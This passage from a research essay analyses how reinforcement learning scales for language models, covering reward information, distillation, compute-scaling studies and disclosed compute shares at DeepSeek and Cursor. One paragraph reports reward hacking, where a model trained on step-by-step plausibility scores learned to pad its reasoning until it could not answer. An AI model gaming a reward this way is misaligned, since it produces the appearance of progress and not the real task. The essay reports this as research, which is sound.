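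He also concedes Ord's basic point that outcome rewards carry few bits of information. RL can't teach a model a language from scratch, and it succeeds only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. Developers therefore rely on "mid-training", a form of continued pretraining on text that resembles the behaviour they want RL to improve.

Mid-training helps by making successes more common before RL begins. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, a success carries about 20 bits, but RL needs about a million attempts to get one. Suppose mid-training first raises the success rate to one in a hundred. Next-token training has then supplied about 13 of those bits, and RL can get the remaining 6.6 from about a hundred attempts, 10,000 times fewer than before.

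In September 2026, Patel (2026) interviewed Millidge, Schulman and Charlie O'Neill, the head of model training at Baseten, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese summary, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Millidge said that mid-training with large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. He may have meant this loosely, since the summary doesn't mention how he measured it. O'Neill said that RL changes a model's parameters very little, which helps to preserve its general abilities but limits how much new knowledge RL can add.

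Schulman gave a reason to be wary of arguments of this kind. He recalled that in OpenAI's early days, some people expected next-token prediction to fail because the important parts of the text contributed so little to the loss that noise would drown them out. Millidge now uses almost the same argument to explain RL's advantage. The prediction about pretraining was wrong because there was enough data to learn the important parts anyway. RL might likewise overcome its shortage of bits with enough attempts, though each attempt takes far more compute than training on a line of text.

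Another reply is that RL is inefficient but that this doesn't matter much. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the optimists' view that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of user sessions. This is a fair answer to complaints about waste, but it doesn't help if RL becomes so expensive that a company can't afford the next increase. Whether that happens depends on how performance grows with RL compute, which Ord has estimated separately.

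Rewards that carry few bits of information can still change a model's behavior a lot, as the example of rewarding answers in French showed. They may also be able to change its goals a lot.

### Training signals that carry more

Ord's limit applies to a single score at the end of an attempt, and developers can give the model more feedback than that. They could start by replacing pass or fail with a finer score. A score with ten levels carries up to 3.3 bits, and a 32-bit number carries up to 32. On Ord's figures, pretraining would still provide more than 900 times as much information per token as a 32-bit score spread over 10,000 tokens, and he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

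Scoring each step gives more information and helps locate mistakes, but in Gernitis's experiment it led to reward hacking. A second model scored how plausible each reasoning step looked, without access to the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to a peak of about 48%, then fell to zero as the model being trained learned to write more and more steps until it ran out of room to answer. This happened partly because the design treated each new line as a step and added up the rewards for all the steps that followed. But a judge without access to the correct answer always leaves some room for reward hacking. Gernitis's runs with an outcome reward, which checked the final answer against the correct one, stayed stable.

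Another option is written feedback inside an episode, which Cursor used to train its coding model, Composer 2.5. A comment such as "this function does not exist in the version installed" identifies both the mistake and its cause. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a 30-token comment carries about 90 bits. If training uses only the final reward, the model reads the comment but doesn't learn those bits. One way to use them is to compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the comment, then train it to behave without the comment as it would have with it.

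The densest of these signals comes from distillation on the model's own outputs. The student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model gives the probability that it would have written each of the same tokens. The reward for a token is

r = log π_T − log π

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π is the student's. Tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does get a positive reward, and the others get a negative one. An attempt of 4,000 tokens thus yields 4,000 rewards. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* presents this as a remedy for RL's fixed number of bits per episode. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model trained this way reached 70% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL.

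That tenfold saving suggests that the shortage of information does make RL use much more compute. But the saving is far smaller than the factor of thousands implied by counting bits, and it depends on having a teacher that can already do the task, which someone has to train first. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of later research, also describes the token-by-token version of the method as brittle on long tasks.

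Denser training signals don't always produce better models. In Gernitis's runs, distillation, which trains the model to resemble its teacher, raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 43%, while an outcome reward for correct answers raised it to about 52%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to distillation, because the teacher typically wrote about 3,200 tokens and the student could write only 1,536.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) find in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* that when checked problems are scarce, outcome rewards are most useful for training a model strong enough to discover better behaviour, and a teacher's token-by-token signal is better for passing that behaviour on to a smaller model. Frontier developers can do something similar with specialist versions of their own models. Lambert lists GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, as going through three stages of RL with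 distillation between them. Models still have to discover the better behaviour through outcome rewards, so distillation reduces the effect of Ord's limit but doesn't remove it.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, avoided this problem by searching through possible continuations. The search found a better move to learn from at nearly every turn, so AlphaGo didn't need a stronger teacher. Researchers haven't found an equally good method for language models. Millidge points out that other established techniques from game-playing RL, such as a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going, have also done worse than simple GRPO-style training.

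### Narrow or general skills

Ord's main prediction is that RL will produce deep but narrow skills. DeepMind's early game-playing systems reached superhuman level in one game at a time, and training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining on text covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose in advance, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. A higher benchmark score would then be weaker evidence of what else a model can do.

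Patel sees signs of this in models that win coding competitions but leave obvious bugs in real software. He suspects that RL rewards quickly matching a problem to a familiar technique, because the model does this far more often than it considers which approach is best. Millidge agrees that RL's gains are uneven but thinks pretraining's are too, and that they seem general only because the training text covers so much.

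By September 2026 the people training these models were describing more transfer than Ord had expected. Millidge said that RL already generalises in practice, and Schulman said that training on tasks with checkable answers had improved models on tasks that are harder to check, which nobody had much reason to expect. Neither gave measurements in the published accounts. Developers had also greatly widened the range of tasks they used for RL, so some of the apparent transfer may come from training on more kinds of work.

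The reassuring argument about AI risk is stronger if RL teaches mostly narrow skills, because a model's behavior outside the trained tasks should then still come largely from pretraining. The more RL's effects spread to other tasks, the less safe it is to assume that.

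## October 2025 to October 2026: how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute

Ord's count of bits gives a reason to expect RL to be inefficient, but it doesn't show how much a model improves with ten times more RL compute. In October 2025, he estimated this in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, using charts OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. He compared RL compute with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers, mostly by writing a longer chain of thought. He concludes that RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, and about 1,000,000-fold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. If he is right, RL will soon become too expensive to scale much further.

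### Ord's estimate, step by step

OpenAI's announcement of o1 shows AIME accuracy against RL compute on one chart and against inference compute on another. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. Ord reads the RL line as half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, but would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The RL figure assumes that the line stays straight over four tenfold increases, twice what the chart covers, although Ord presumes it is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

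Without rounding, the same readings give a lower number. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so gaining 60 points would take 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times more compute. In the later chart, which includes both o1 and o3, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. At that rate, gaining 60 points would take about 7,400 times more compute. So 10,000 is a little high, but the two charts agree fairly well.

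Ord also checked the estimate against charts of performance by number of tokens. If the RL line is half as steep as the inference line, ten times more RL should be worth about three times more inference (the square root of 10 is 3.2). OpenAI trained o3 with ten times more compute than o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on a software test and a science test. This would fit the estimate if GPT-5 had ten times more RL than o3, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the comparison can't confirm it. The comparison of o3 with o1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because better data or algorithms could have saved some of o3's tokens, in which case the extra RL compute was worth even less than Ord supposes.

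Ord notes that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. He takes from two earlier studies, one of them on board games, the estimate that 1,000 times more inference compute improves capability about as much as 100 times more training compute. Matching the gain from one GPT generation would therefore take 1,000 times more inference compute, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute, since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases. Ord calls this an educated guess.

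The answer is sensitive to both exchange rates because they multiply in the exponent. The table shows how much it changes when either rate changes.

| Tenfold increases in inference that match one in pretraining | Tenfold increases in RL that match one in inference | RL increase that matches 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1,000,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | about 250,000 times |
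| 1.5 | 1.5 | about 32,000 times |
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 times |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 times |

Ord thinks RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training, because it started from almost nothing. By his estimate of how much RL compute improves performance, all of that growth was worth roughly one GPT generation. Another millionfold increase, starting from a model like Grok 4 whose RL compute supposedly matched its pretraining compute, would multiply the total cost by something like a million. Ord illustrates this by saying xAI would have to replace each chip in Colossus with five data centres the size of Colossus, then run them on as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

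In October, Ord expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute. The November paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL. He had earlier claimed that the field may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but the paper claims only that the field may be losing that ability.

He thinks inference provided most of the earlier gains, and he expects it to provide most of the remaining ones. As an example, he compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, which was probably the model it came from. At the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using chains of thought about 30 times longer. Unlike the cost of RL, the cost of those tokens recurs every time someone uses the model.

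One reader of the essay objected that this treats RL and inference as substitutes. The reader argued that without RL, a model given 100 times more tokens mostly wastes them, so RL raises the level that extra inference can reach. Ord agreed that RL makes long chains of thought useful, and said he thought most of its benefit came from this. The 10,000-to-100 comparison therefore applies only to scores that a model could reach with either more RL or more inference.

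### Why a constant penalty doesn't flatten the curve

Ord wrote that the poor scaling fits the information inefficiency he had described a month earlier. Another reader pointed out a mistake in that connection. Suppose performance in pretraining follows

P = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. If RL gets only 1/k as much information from each unit of compute, then RL with compute C teaches as much as pretraining with compute C/k, and

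P = a + b · log₁₀(C/k) = a − b · log₁₀(k) + b · log₁₀(C)

A constant penalty k, whether ten or a million, lowers the whole line but leaves its slope at b. RL would start far behind pretraining, but each tenfold increase in compute would add as much as it does in pretraining. The line becomes flatter only if k grows during training.

Ord accepted the point and suggested that k does grow, because attempts get longer while each reward still carries at most one bit. He cited DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero, in which the average attempt grew more or less linearly from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the length of an attempt is proportional to the number of steps so far, n, then total compute is proportional to n². A hundred times more compute therefore pays for only ten times more steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

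P = a + b · log₁₀(n) = a′ + (b/2) · log₁₀(C)

and the slope against compute is half what it would have been. If length grows as n to the power m, the slope falls by a factor of m + 1.

This explains much of the gap but not all. RL needs six tenfold increases in compute to match two in pretraining, so its slope is a third of pretraining's, while longer attempts would only reduce it to half. R1-Zero's attempts also had some length at the start, so the effect is weaker early on. With the figures Ord quotes, the slope falls by a factor of about 1.35 after 500 steps and 1.9 by the end of the run. Ord offered the calculation tentatively and agreed that information inefficiency can't be the whole explanation.

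The reader who raised the objection guessed that matching the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute takes 1.5 to 2 tenfold increases in RL compute. At that rate, a gain the size of a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, not a million times more. Part of the reasoning was economic. While RL compute was cheap, companies had more reason to add compute than to build new training problems, and a model that sees the same problems too often gets better at them without getting much better at anything else. Once compute becomes the larger expense, companies will spend more on problems, and the slope of performance against RL compute should recover somewhat.

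### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) concedes a good deal to Ord. For tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL. Harder tasks also tend to need more steps, so a model that has learned to do them through RL still costs a lot to run.

The reply is more skeptical of the 10,000 figure, which depends on slopes read from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute numbers. Ord's November paper partly answers this by using a later version of the o1 charts, which marks relative compute and confirms the factor of 100. But the evidence still comes from one company's models on one mathematics exam.

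Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute when RL was a small part of the total cost, and it has probably found better algorithms and training problems since. Much of the later effort also went into new domains, where gains wouldn't show up on AIME.

Epoch AI reports that the inference cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall fivefold to tenfold a year, because of smaller models, shorter reasoning and cheaper chips. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because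 small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in other use.

At that rate, falling costs would offset a threefold rise in tokens (equivalent to a tenfold increase in RL compute) in six to eight months, and a hundredfold rise in two to three years. This helps anyone content with last year's capabilities, but a company that wants the best model available still has to pay full price when that model is new. Cheaper inference also does not make RL training scale better.

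### Ceilings and efficiency

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of more compute from the effect of a better recipe. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this, in work done largely at Meta. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, and they fitted this curve to the results:

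R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. At C = C_mid, the model has made half of its possible gain. B measures efficiency, because a larger B makes the curve steeper. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. That is about nine times as much for the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, which had a B of 2.01. With an older rule for turning scores into updates, B was 1.77, and the figure is about twelve times.

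Some changes to a recipe raise its ceiling, while others only help the model approach it sooner. In the early experiments, doing the model's last calculation in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the margin of 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues estimated by repeating a run three times. Most other choices, such as how to normalise the scores, mainly affected efficiency. When the team raised the limit on an attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but approached a higher ceiling. Keeping attempts short, the obvious remedy for the lengthening that Ord described, can therefore lower the ceiling.

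A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run also closely predicted the later results when the team extended the run to 100,000. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, and its estimated performance ceiling was much higher.

This evidence counts both for and against Ord. Epoch AI cites the same experiments to show that the slope isn't fixed, since ScaleRL's slope is more than twice GRPO's over comparable ranges. But an S-shaped curve eventually falls below the straight line that Ord extended. For the 8-billion-parameter model, no amount of extra compute would have taken ScaleRL much past 61% on those problems. To keep improving, a company has to raise the ceiling with a larger model, new problems or longer attempts. OpenAI may have done all three between o1 and o3, in which case its long straight line combines several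 such curves.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at the effect of model size. They used GRPO to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure L is the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong, and they fitted

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

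Here N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by the same proportion. With k = 0.1, a value within the plotted range, the cut is about 21%, so an error rate of 40% would fall to about 32%. Larger models have a higher k and learn more from the same compute, but the benefit of adding parameters diminishes and is small beyond 32 billion. At the lower compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps.

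Tan and colleagues also found that training repeatedly on a small set of problems worked nearly as well as training on a larger set. Performance depended mainly on the number of training steps. A shortage of problems therefore looks less serious, at least for mathematics at this scale. Their runs used up to roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundredth of what R1-Zero used. In a much longer run, a model might well learn all it can from a small set before training ends.

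Microsoft has reported much longer runs. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* described a model with 35 billion active parameters whose scores on mathematics and two kinds of coding rose log-linearly over many thousands of RL steps. Microsoft AI had kept worked examples of reasoning out of the model's earlier training, which left a lot of room for RL to improve it. The result is evidence against an early plateau, but each doubling of the steps adds only the same gain, and takes four times the compute if attempts lengthen in proportion to the steps. The finished model scores 97% on AIME 2025, so it has almost no room left to improve on that test.

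A straight line and the middle of an S-curve are hard to tell apart until the curve starts to bend. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026 in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and coding, and found that both shapes fitted the results almost perfectly. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but not for coding and planning.

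If a good fit can't settle the shape of the curve at twice the compute, the o1 chart alone couldn't justify Ord's extension of the line by a factor of 100. The later o3 chart supports that extension, but no such evidence supports his extension to a factor of a million. Anyone else who expects the line to continue also needs data at higher compute.

### The best split between pretraining and RL

All of these studies take the pretrained model as given. Shen and colleagues varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This would be far too expensive with ordinary language models, so they used chess, where small models can learn something useful and a program can check every move.

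Shen and colleagues wrote each chess move as four tokens from an 81-token vocabulary and pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, so the chain of thought consists only of chess moves. Finally, they trained the models with RL on 62,300 puzzles, giving a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. To compare the stages, they used four model sizes and 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

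Most of their RL runs were too short to show a ceiling, so they used a straight line in place of an S-curve. The joint law is

R = f(L) + g(N,T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of test puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, C_RL is RL compute and C_ref is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. The first term, f(L), is the score that a model with that loss would reach after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The second term adjusts that score for using more or less RL compute, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase.

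Pretraining improves both terms. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score almost exactly (a correlation of 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP). Models pretrained on more tokens, T, also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between g and the logarithm of T. The number of parameters, N, had a smaller effect on g.

A short calculation shows what this means for dividing a budget. Let a be the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute with RL held fixed, and g the gain from a tenfold increase in RL with pretraining held fixed. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other makes no difference, so

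a / C_pretraining = g / C_RL

and RL's share of the total is g / (a + g). If a and g never changed, the best share would be the same at every budget. It rises with the budget only if RL's slope gets steeper or pretraining's gets flatter. In the chess models, both happened.

For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best measured split rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues then combined their law with the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts pretraining loss from model size and number of tokens, to calculate the best split for budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. RL's best share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does.

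A share of 28% means that g is about 0.4 times a, so RL's best share in this setting is more than a quarter of the compute even though a tenfold increase in RL helps less than half as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. Ord's own estimates put g at a third of a, which by the same formula makes the best share 25%. His pessimism about returns therefore implies slower progress for the money, but not that RL will stay a small part of training. RL would still take about a quarter of the final run for as long as pretraining also keeps improving the model. If pretraining has stalled, as Ord believes, a is smaller and RL's best share is larger.

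The best share of compute for RL also depends on the developer's goal. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL added little to the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. By that measure, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Researchers still disagree about whether RL adds abilities or only selects among existing ones. Shen and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, report results that fit one view on some tasks and the other view on others.

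To see whether the law extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text, and ran RL from checkpoints along the way. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and more tokens predicted faster improvement. This is some evidence that the law extends beyond chess, but the experiment used one model size and didn't work out a best split, so the rising share has been found only in chess.

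### Why the chess result doesn't give a figure for frontier models

Under the Chinchilla law, compute grows with roughly the square of model size, so going from 50 million to 680 million parameters takes about 185 times more compute. RL's best share rises by 8 percentage points over that range, or about 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the trend continued from 10²¹ FLOP to the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, RL's best share would reach around half.

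That calculation extends the trend by a factor of 500,000, starting from a simulation that already went beyond the models Shen and colleagues had trained. If the trend instead flattened soon after 28%, the share would stay near 30%, and the results could look much the same over the range they studied. The law must also fail at some point, because a straight line eventually predicts that the model solves more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues saw this begin on easy puzzles, where the stronger models had little left to gain and their slopes shrank. They present their numbers as a description of a controlled setting, not as predictions for language models.

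Chess also differs from a general-purpose model's work in ways that could raise or lower the best share of compute to spend on RL. Every game in the chess pretraining data is relevant to the puzzles, whereas only a small part of a web corpus helps with any one task, so RL aimed at particular skills might help a language model more. Some skills, such as working for hours with a company's software tools, hardly appear in text, and a developer may have to teach them through RL whatever share the formula gives. But chess puzzles are plentiful and a program can mark them perfectly. A developer with too few good environments would run out of useful RL before it reached the calculated share.

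Finally, Shen and colleagues allocated a budget of FLOP, while companies mostly allocate chip-hours. The formula works in either unit, because a tenfold increase in one is a tenfold increase in the other. But if RL performs a fifth as many FLOP per chip-hour as pretraining, which is in the middle of the estimates for Grok 4, a company that uses 28% of its chip-hours for RL uses only about 7% of its FLOP for RL.

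## December 2025 to late 2026: disclosed shares and what limits them

Shen and colleagues could choose how much of their compute went to RL, but for commercial models, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. DeepSeek and Cursor have given figures for four models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) puts the model's post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that post-training this coding model took more compute than pretraining its base model. According to VentureBeat, Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute for the next version, Composer 2, went into its base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of that model's compute went to "additional training and RL".

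| Model and date | Disclosed figure | Unit | What the later training includes | Later training divided by the base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Post-training "exceeding 10%" of pretraining | "Cost" | All post-training | Over 0.1 |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Post-training "surpasses" pretraining | "Compute" | All post-training | Over 1 |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | About a quarter from the base model | "Compute" | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | About 3 |
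| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% in "additional training and RL" | "Compute" | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | About 5.7 |

None of these figures covers RL alone, and Cursor's don't specify FLOP or chip-hours.

### DeepSeek's 10%

DeepSeek most likely meant chip-hours or money by "cost". V3.2 descends from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 2.66 million H800-hours. If DeepSeek was comparing against that run, 10% is about 266,000 hours, or $530,000 at $2 an hour. The whole R1 project took 5.5% as many hours as V3's pretraining, so on that assumption DeepSeek's post-training had at least nearly doubled in under a year.

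The ratio in FLOP was probably lower. If post-training ran at an eighth to a nineteenth of pretraining's efficiency, as R1-Zero did, 10% of the chip-hours would be about 0.5% to 1.3% of the FLOP. With the smaller efficiency gap in the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, the FLOP share would be about 4%.

V3.2's RL is also hard to count because DeepSeek used a specialist recipe like the one Lambert describes. It used large-scale RL to train separate models for six fields, including mathematics, programming and searching with tools. These models generated training examples for the final model, which went through thousands of further RL steps. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether the 10% includes the specialists' RL.

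DeepSeek gave the figure while arguing that open models had fallen behind closed ones, partly because open-model developers spent too little on post-training. This implies that DeepSeek thought its closed competitors were spending more, but it had no access to their budgets.

### How Cursor's share reached 85%

Composer 1.5 is the clearest of Cursor's three cases because Cursor made it by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. If Composer 1.5's post-training was nearly all RL and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, then Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor's announcement doesn't identify the base model or its size, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into an amount of compute.

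The improvement was fairly modest. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 38.0% for Composer 1 and 44.2% for Composer 1.5 on CursorBench, an internal test made from its engineers' coding sessions. That is a little under 5 points for each tenfold increase in RL, since a twentyfold increase is about 1.3 tenfold increases on a log scale. On two public coding tests, scores rose by 8 and 9 points over the whole twentyfold increase. Some of these gains may not come from the extra compute, since Cursor also taught Composer 1.5 to summarise its own work when it ran out of context.

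Robinson gave the figure for Composer 2 after a developer discovered that the model started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor hadn't mentioned this at launch. The developer found the name in Cursor's network traffic and wrote that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Robinson confirmed the connection, and Digital Applied (2026) dates his post about compute to 20 March. Cursor had a reason to emphasise its own contribution, though that doesn't make the number wrong.

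The three quarters that Cursor added included continued pretraining as well as RL. In its public statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot credits Cursor with both. According to the technical report, Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning before starting RL. Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Neither of Cursor's two percentages separates continued pretraining from RL, and RL's share depends heavily on the split. The table omits the short fine-tuning stage.

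| Continued pretraining as a share of Cursor's own training | RL's share of all compute, Composer 2 | RL's share of all compute, Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 85% |
| 25% | 56% | 64% |
| 50% | 38% | 43% |
| 75% | 19% | 21% |

RL used more than half of Composer 2.5's compute only if continued pretraining used less than about 41% of Cursor's part of that compute. For Composer 2, the threshold is a third.

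Starting from another company's model also raises the share, because the base model is small by frontier standards. Build Fast with AI, a blog that describes a chart Cursor published, divides Composer 2.5's remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and the further training that produced K2.5. Digital Applied gives 15.5 trillion tokens for K2's pretraining. If K2 had the same 32 billion active parameters as K2.5, this took:

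6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

K2.5 would then have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and Composer 2.5 about 4 × 10²⁵, of which Cursor's part was 3.4 × 10²⁵. (This assumes that Cursor was comparing FLOP. If it was comparing chip-hours, its part was probably smaller.)

If a company used the same 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to further train a base model that had taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Nesov's estimate for Grok 3), the later training would be 11% of pretraining, compared with 570% for Cursor's. The ratio would fall less if the company instead kept the number of RL tokens the same, because each token takes more compute on a bigger model. Only the extra pretraining tokens would then lower the ratio.

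Measured in money, Cursor's share is even less informative about how a frontier company would divide its budget. Moonshot had already paid for Kimi's pretraining, so Cursor could spend its whole training budget on the later stages. Cursor has announced a larger model, trained from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) using ten times as much total compute. On the estimate above, that is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A breakdown for that model would be much more informative, because it would include the developers' own pretraining.

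Cursor's test results suggest that three times the base model's compute produced rather specialised skills. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. Cursor measured only 65.1% for Kimi with its own software, which would make the gain 8.6 points, about a third of the gain on CursorBench. This fits Ord's prediction that RL produces deep but narrow skills, although continued pretraining on code would also have specialised the model.

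Cursor found one sign that RL did more than select among solutions the model could already produce. During RL, Composer 2 improved both on single attempts and on the best of several. In the chess experiments, by contrast, RL added little to the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

### OpenAI's pretraining stalls and resumes

The evidence for closed companies is indirect and mostly concerns OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. If that is right, GPT-5's RL used less compute than GPT-4.5's whole training run, so OpenAI's RL had not yet reached the scale of the largest training runs.

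Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds to Epoch AI's explanation by considering OpenAI's chip supply. If GPT-5 had continued the hundredfold growth of earlier generations, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably for about three months. By one estimate, serving users took 44% of OpenAI's compute, which would leave the equivalent of 280,000 GPUs. The run would have taken at least 70% of those.

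OpenAI may also have been reluctant to do another very large pretraining run. You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. But Epoch AI's researchers saw this as a pause and expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

SemiAnalysis has claimed that several of OpenAI's flagship models shared one base model. If so, the RL-to-pretraining ratio of any single model understates how much compute OpenAI used for RL relative to pretraining. Suppose OpenAI pretrained a base model with 100 units of compute, then trained three models from it with 10, 30 and 90 units of RL. Each model's RL used less compute than pretraining, but together they used 130 units.

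OpenAI published more direct evidence about its base models on 22 November 2026, a date that comes from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict text they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss:

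L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model assigns to each actual token, given the tokens before it. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, e⁻ᴸ is the geometric mean of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training.

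Microsoft then tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same text with the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). In an announcement quoted by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman put MAI-2 close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
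| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
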